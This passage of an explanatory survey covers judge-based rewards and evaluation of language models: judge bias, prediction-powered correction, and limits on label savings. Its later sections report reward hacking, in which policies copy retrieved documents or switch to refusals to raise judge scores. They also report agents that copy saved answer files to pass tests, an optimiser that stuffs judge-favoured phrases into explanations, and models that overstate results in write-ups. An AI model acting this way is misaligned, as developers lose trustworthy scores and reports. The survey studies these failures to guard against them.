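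*EvoRS* (2026) applies a related idea to writing and roleplay while also training the policy. It uses the policy's latest answers to create and compare new versions of the reward system. Based on ablations, the paper attributes the gains to updating the policy and reward system together.

### What still comes from outside

These methods use less human labelling during training, but most still depend on outside information. J-Zero starts from a judge trained on millions of preferences. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* began by using answers that people had ranked to teach its model to judge. Chen and colleagues use answer keys. UCoE identifies what makes an answer better by comparing the answering model's work with a larger model's, and it also uses a larger model to apply the criteria.

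A judge can also draw on documents. In *SCOPE* (2026), a challenger and a solver improve together while the judge stays fixed, but the judge writes its rubrics from the document each task is based on. It can therefore check facts it never learned in training. *SCOPE* also filters the tasks, because without filters the challenger wrote generic tasks unrelated to the document.

SERL and G-Zero use the least outside information during training. However, SERL starts from an already post-trained model, and both methods include human-written rules to prevent known problems, such as growing length and repetition. Neither can detect when a consistent verdict is wrong or when a hint made an answer worse.

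J-Zero provides the best evidence that a fixed amount of outside information can produce more improvement when the judge keeps learning. Chu and colleagues leave to future work a version in which a single base model plays all three roles. Testing it would show how much of the improvement remains without the preference data used to train the starting judge.

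## Telling whether the model has really improved

When a task has known answers, a developer can save some of them for a *held-out check*, as Zhou did, and never use them as rewards. Without an answer key, researchers often ask another language model to compare the new model's answers with a baseline's. They report the *win rate*, the share of comparisons that the new model wins. Much of the evidence for self-rewarding training and SERL consisted of win rates, and some of J-Zero's gains on uncheckable tasks were also measured this way.

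### How two judges can agree on a false gain

A win rate can mislead if the judge that awards it is biased toward the same kind of answer as the judge used in training. In an invented example, a model gets 50 of 100 questions right both before and after training, which changes only the tone of its wrong answers, from plain to confident. The training judge accepts 90% of right answers, 20% of plain wrong answers and 70% of confident wrong answers. The test judge comes from another company and is stricter about wrong answers. It accepts 90% of right answers, 10% of plain wrong answers and 50% of confident wrong answers.

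| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 50 |
| Confident wrong answers | 10 | 40 |
| Plain wrong answers | 40 | 10 |
| Accepted by the training judge | 60 | 75 |
| Accepted by the test judge | 54 | 66 |

The test judge's scores rise by 12 points even though the policy is no better than before. A win rate would have the same problem, because the judge would often rate a confident wrong answer above a plain one.

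Real judges do share preferences of this kind. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) made a second version of each of 200 answers, with the same content plus source labels or other material that looked like citations. Judges could declare a tie, which was always the correct verdict. GPT-5.5 chose the version with the added material 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%.

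Telling the judges to ignore citations reduced the bias, but strict instructions also made them call some pairs a tie when the answer without citations had more complete reasoning. Stripping the citation formatting from both answers before comparing them worked better. The judges then chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases. Both remedies require knowing about the bias in advance.

A difference between two models' scores can disappear when another model judges their answers. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study with 30 test cases, compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with a Llama model. Haiku scored 0.10 higher on one measure when a Haiku model was the judge. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the same answers, the difference was −0.02, too small to tell the models apart.

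### Correcting a judge with human labels

A developer can measure a judge's bias without knowing what causes it. People grade a small random sample of the policy's answers, and the judge grades those answers and many more. The developer then subtracts the judge's average error on the sample from the average score it gave the rest. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*.

Let $s$ be a person's verdict on an answer (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and $\tilde{s}$ the judge's verdict. With $n$ answers that both have graded and $N$ that only the judge has graded, the corrected estimate is

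$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde{s}_j\right)$$

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. On a separate sample of 200, people accept 124 (62%) and the judge accepts 154 (77%). The judge's rate is 15 points higher than people's, so subtracting 15 points from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 65%.

This estimate is still uncertain because 200 labels measure the judge's error only roughly. If the judge wrongly accepted 36 of those answers and wrongly rejected 6, the 95% margin is about 6 points either way. The human labels alone would have given 62%, with a margin of about 7 points. So the 10,000 judge scores add only as much precision as about 47 extra human labels would. A refined version of the method, which gives the judge less weight when its verdicts agree only loosely with people's, would raise this to about 85.

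The developer also has to collect new labels after training. In the first example, the test judge scored the model 4 points too high before training and 16 points too high afterwards. Subtracting 4 from both scores would still leave a false gain of 12 points. And if each corrected score has a margin of error of 6 points, the margin on the difference is about 8.5, which is too wide to confirm a typical gain of a few points. Grading both versions on the same questions would usually narrow that margin.

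### Why a weak judge can at most halve the labels

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how many human labels this kind of correction can save, focusing mainly on new models that may be better than any available judge.

Uncorrected scores can be badly wrong in that situation. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-no questions, gets 80 right, and marks other models against its own answers. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets those 80 plus 15 more. The judge marks the extra right answers as wrong, so A scores 95 and B, the better model, scores 85. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking always reverses when every model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right. They also tried Llama 3 70B as a judge of the ten best models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Llama answered 79% of the questions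 correctly, but its labels strongly distorted the ranking.

Human labels can correct the ranking, but the saving depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. However many answers the judge grades, it can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

The main theorem covers judges that give the right verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the model gives the right answer. For these judges, $\rho^2$ can't exceed 0.5, so they can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than a factor of two. A developer who would need 1,000 human labels without such a judge still needs at least 500 with one.

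To see why, take a model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge that gives the right verdict on 90 of those answers. The saving depends on which 10 mistakes the judge makes:

| The judge's mistakes | $\rho^2$ | Labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects 10 right answers | 0.44 | 556 |
| Rejects 5 right answers and accepts 5 wrong ones | 0.20 | 802 |
| Accepts all 10 wrong answers | 0 | 1,000 |

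Even in the first row, half of the 20 answers that the judge rejects are right, so a rejection is as likely to be the judge's mistake as the model's. The judge in the second row has no overall bias, because it accepts exactly 90 answers. But the developer can't know that without labels, and collecting them takes nearly as much work as measuring the model directly. All three judges agree with people 90% of the time, so a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that using a judge will save work.

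The theorem assumes yes-or-no verdicts, a random sample of human labels, and a method whose estimates are right on average. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for the standard correction when the judge gives probabilities instead. The most important assumption is that the judge is no better at judging than the model is at answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. So using a judge can save more human labels on tasks where judging is easier than answering.

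In their tests with yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often well below two. Those models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used.

### Methods that make other assumptions

Several methods from 2026 save labels by giving up one of these assumptions. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept a small bias in return for an estimate that varies less from sample to sample. Their method uses the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of all answers, the policy's accuracy is

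$$a = \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

In the first example, the test judge accepts 66% of answers after training, with a false-positive rate of 0.42 and a J of 0.48. The formula gives (0.66 − 0.42) ÷ 0.48, or 50%, which is correct. But if the false-positive rate is estimated from a sample with 50 wrong answers, the estimate could easily be 0.32 by chance, and the formula would then give 59%.

Shen and colleagues therefore limit both rates to a plausible range, then look for the accuracy and the error rates in that range that best fit all the verdicts. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when they also treated the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 43% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

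By default, the range comes from the same human labels. A developer could instead use outside knowledge of the judge, but a range measured on an earlier version of the policy might no longer hold.

In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) select which answers people will label instead of sampling them at random. They want to measure how closely a judge's scores follow people's, rather than how good the policy is. They first have other language models score every answer. They then draw 20 possible samples and choose the one where the judge agrees with those models about as closely as it does on the full set. This cut the number of human labels needed by 32.5%. The method helps only if a sample that is typical of the judge's agreement with the models is also typical of its agreement with people.

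Another approach limits the harm a judge's biases can do without checking its scores against the truth. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) change features such as an answer's formatting and record how far the judge's scores move. They then compress the scores and add random noise so that such changes rarely make a large difference. The guarantee covers only the fixed test set and biases no larger than the ones they measured, and a stable score may still be incorrect.

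### High scores for copying and refusing

Known answers can reveal failures that a reference-free judge would reward. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search system gives the model documents to use in its answer, and a judge often checks whether those documents support the answer. The model can pass this check by copying the documents.

Nagori (*Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, 2026) trained policies on easily computed measures of word overlap, as proxies for the criteria that reference-free judges use. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, the trained policies averaged 0.21 accuracy, compared with 0.51 for the original model. A reference-free judge would have rated their copied text as highly faithful to the documents.

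The accuracy figure counts only answers that a policy stated itself, so its fall doesn't necessarily mean the policies lost medical knowledge. When a policy gave its answer first and copied text afterwards, the answer survived. Still, the system is worse for a user who asks a question and gets back a passage from the source. The policies also weren't trained on a judge's actual scores, so the experiment is indirect evidence of what such training would do.

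Missing scores made the problem harder to see. RAGAS Faithfulness, a common judge-based measure, returned no score for 28% to 41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% for the original model. An average covers only the scored answers, so a developer should also report how many there were.

Penalties didn't reliably prevent shortcuts. A penalty on badly formatted answers raised Nagori's copying rate to 0.99, compared with 0.27 when the answers were only cleaned up. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) penalised copying directly, and the policy began to refuse instead. Refusals reached 69.3% three quarters of the way through training, yet the reward ended at 92.0, up from about 87 for the original model. Rewarding only supported sentences that the policy wrote itself reduced both copying and refusals.

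Refusing to answer can also be sensible, so a fair comparison has to allow for it. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trained small models on trivia questions where they could answer "I don't know". It compared them with untrained models that abstained equally often, based on how much their answers agreed across 32 attempts. With Claude Sonnet as the training judge, the trained models beat this baseline by an average of only 0.3 points on the true reward. Training had apparently taught them mostly when to abstain, which the untrained models could already work out by answering repeatedly.

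### When agents do research

Long projects are harder to grade, partly because the judge may see only the agent's own account of its work. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that testing whether the code works can't replace an expert's view of whether the research answers its question.

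In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI used a measurable result to test whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. A judge that read only the write-ups could easily have overrated the work, since judge models often miss claims that go beyond the evidence. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

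### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Some systems improve by changing a model's prompt instead of its weights. One model proposes new instructions, the system tests them, and a judge's score helps decide whether to keep them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes eleven ways this went wrong over several months of work on contract review and code assessment.

In one case, the system was adjusting a judge's prompt to make its ratings of code match the ratings on file. The optimiser replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote text that the scoring program couldn't read, so the program recorded a default rating of 3 out of 5 for everything, which happened to be closer to the ratings on file than the judge's usual 4s and 5s. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt as the best one.

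In another case, agents found saved files that contained the expected answers and copied them. They passed all 47 cases in a contract test, but only 68.1% without the files. The perfect score revealed the copying, because one faulty case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Wahi now plants impossible cases in tests so that a score of 100% triggers an investigation.

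The optimiser also learned which terms the judge favoured, and instructed an agent to begin every explanation with standard phrases full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

Human labels also caused errors. A software bug had marked some contracts as compliant when reviewers had said they weren't. When an agent correctly pointed out missing tax clauses, the judge marked the answer wrong, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. Anyone who uses human labels to correct a judge therefore also has to check the labels.

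Wahi therefore treats the judge's approval only as advice. Fixed rules can block a change the judge has approved, and the system retests the new prompt before keeping it. These safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes in about 50 rounds. In six of those cases, the judge had approved a change that made performance worse, and one of these changes lowered a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

The evidence that the remaining changes brought real improvement is weaker. On the largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this good evidence that the gain carries over to new cases. But 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases, and rerunning an unchanged test could move the result by one case. All the models also came from one company's model family.

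*Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) compared judges inside and outside the training loop for self-driving and robot-control systems rather than language models. In the driving experiments, the outside judge tested each of 15 updated policies in a city not used in training and rejected them all. With the inside judge, the loop kept one update in every run, and each of those updates performed worse in the new city than the policy it replaced.

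On robot manipulation, the inside judge made fewer serious mistakes. It kept one harmful update and rejected three useful ones, but the policies' average success rate still rose by 21 points, about as much as the 18-point rise with the outside judge. From new starting positions, the gains shrank to 2 points with the inside judge and 6 with the outside judge.
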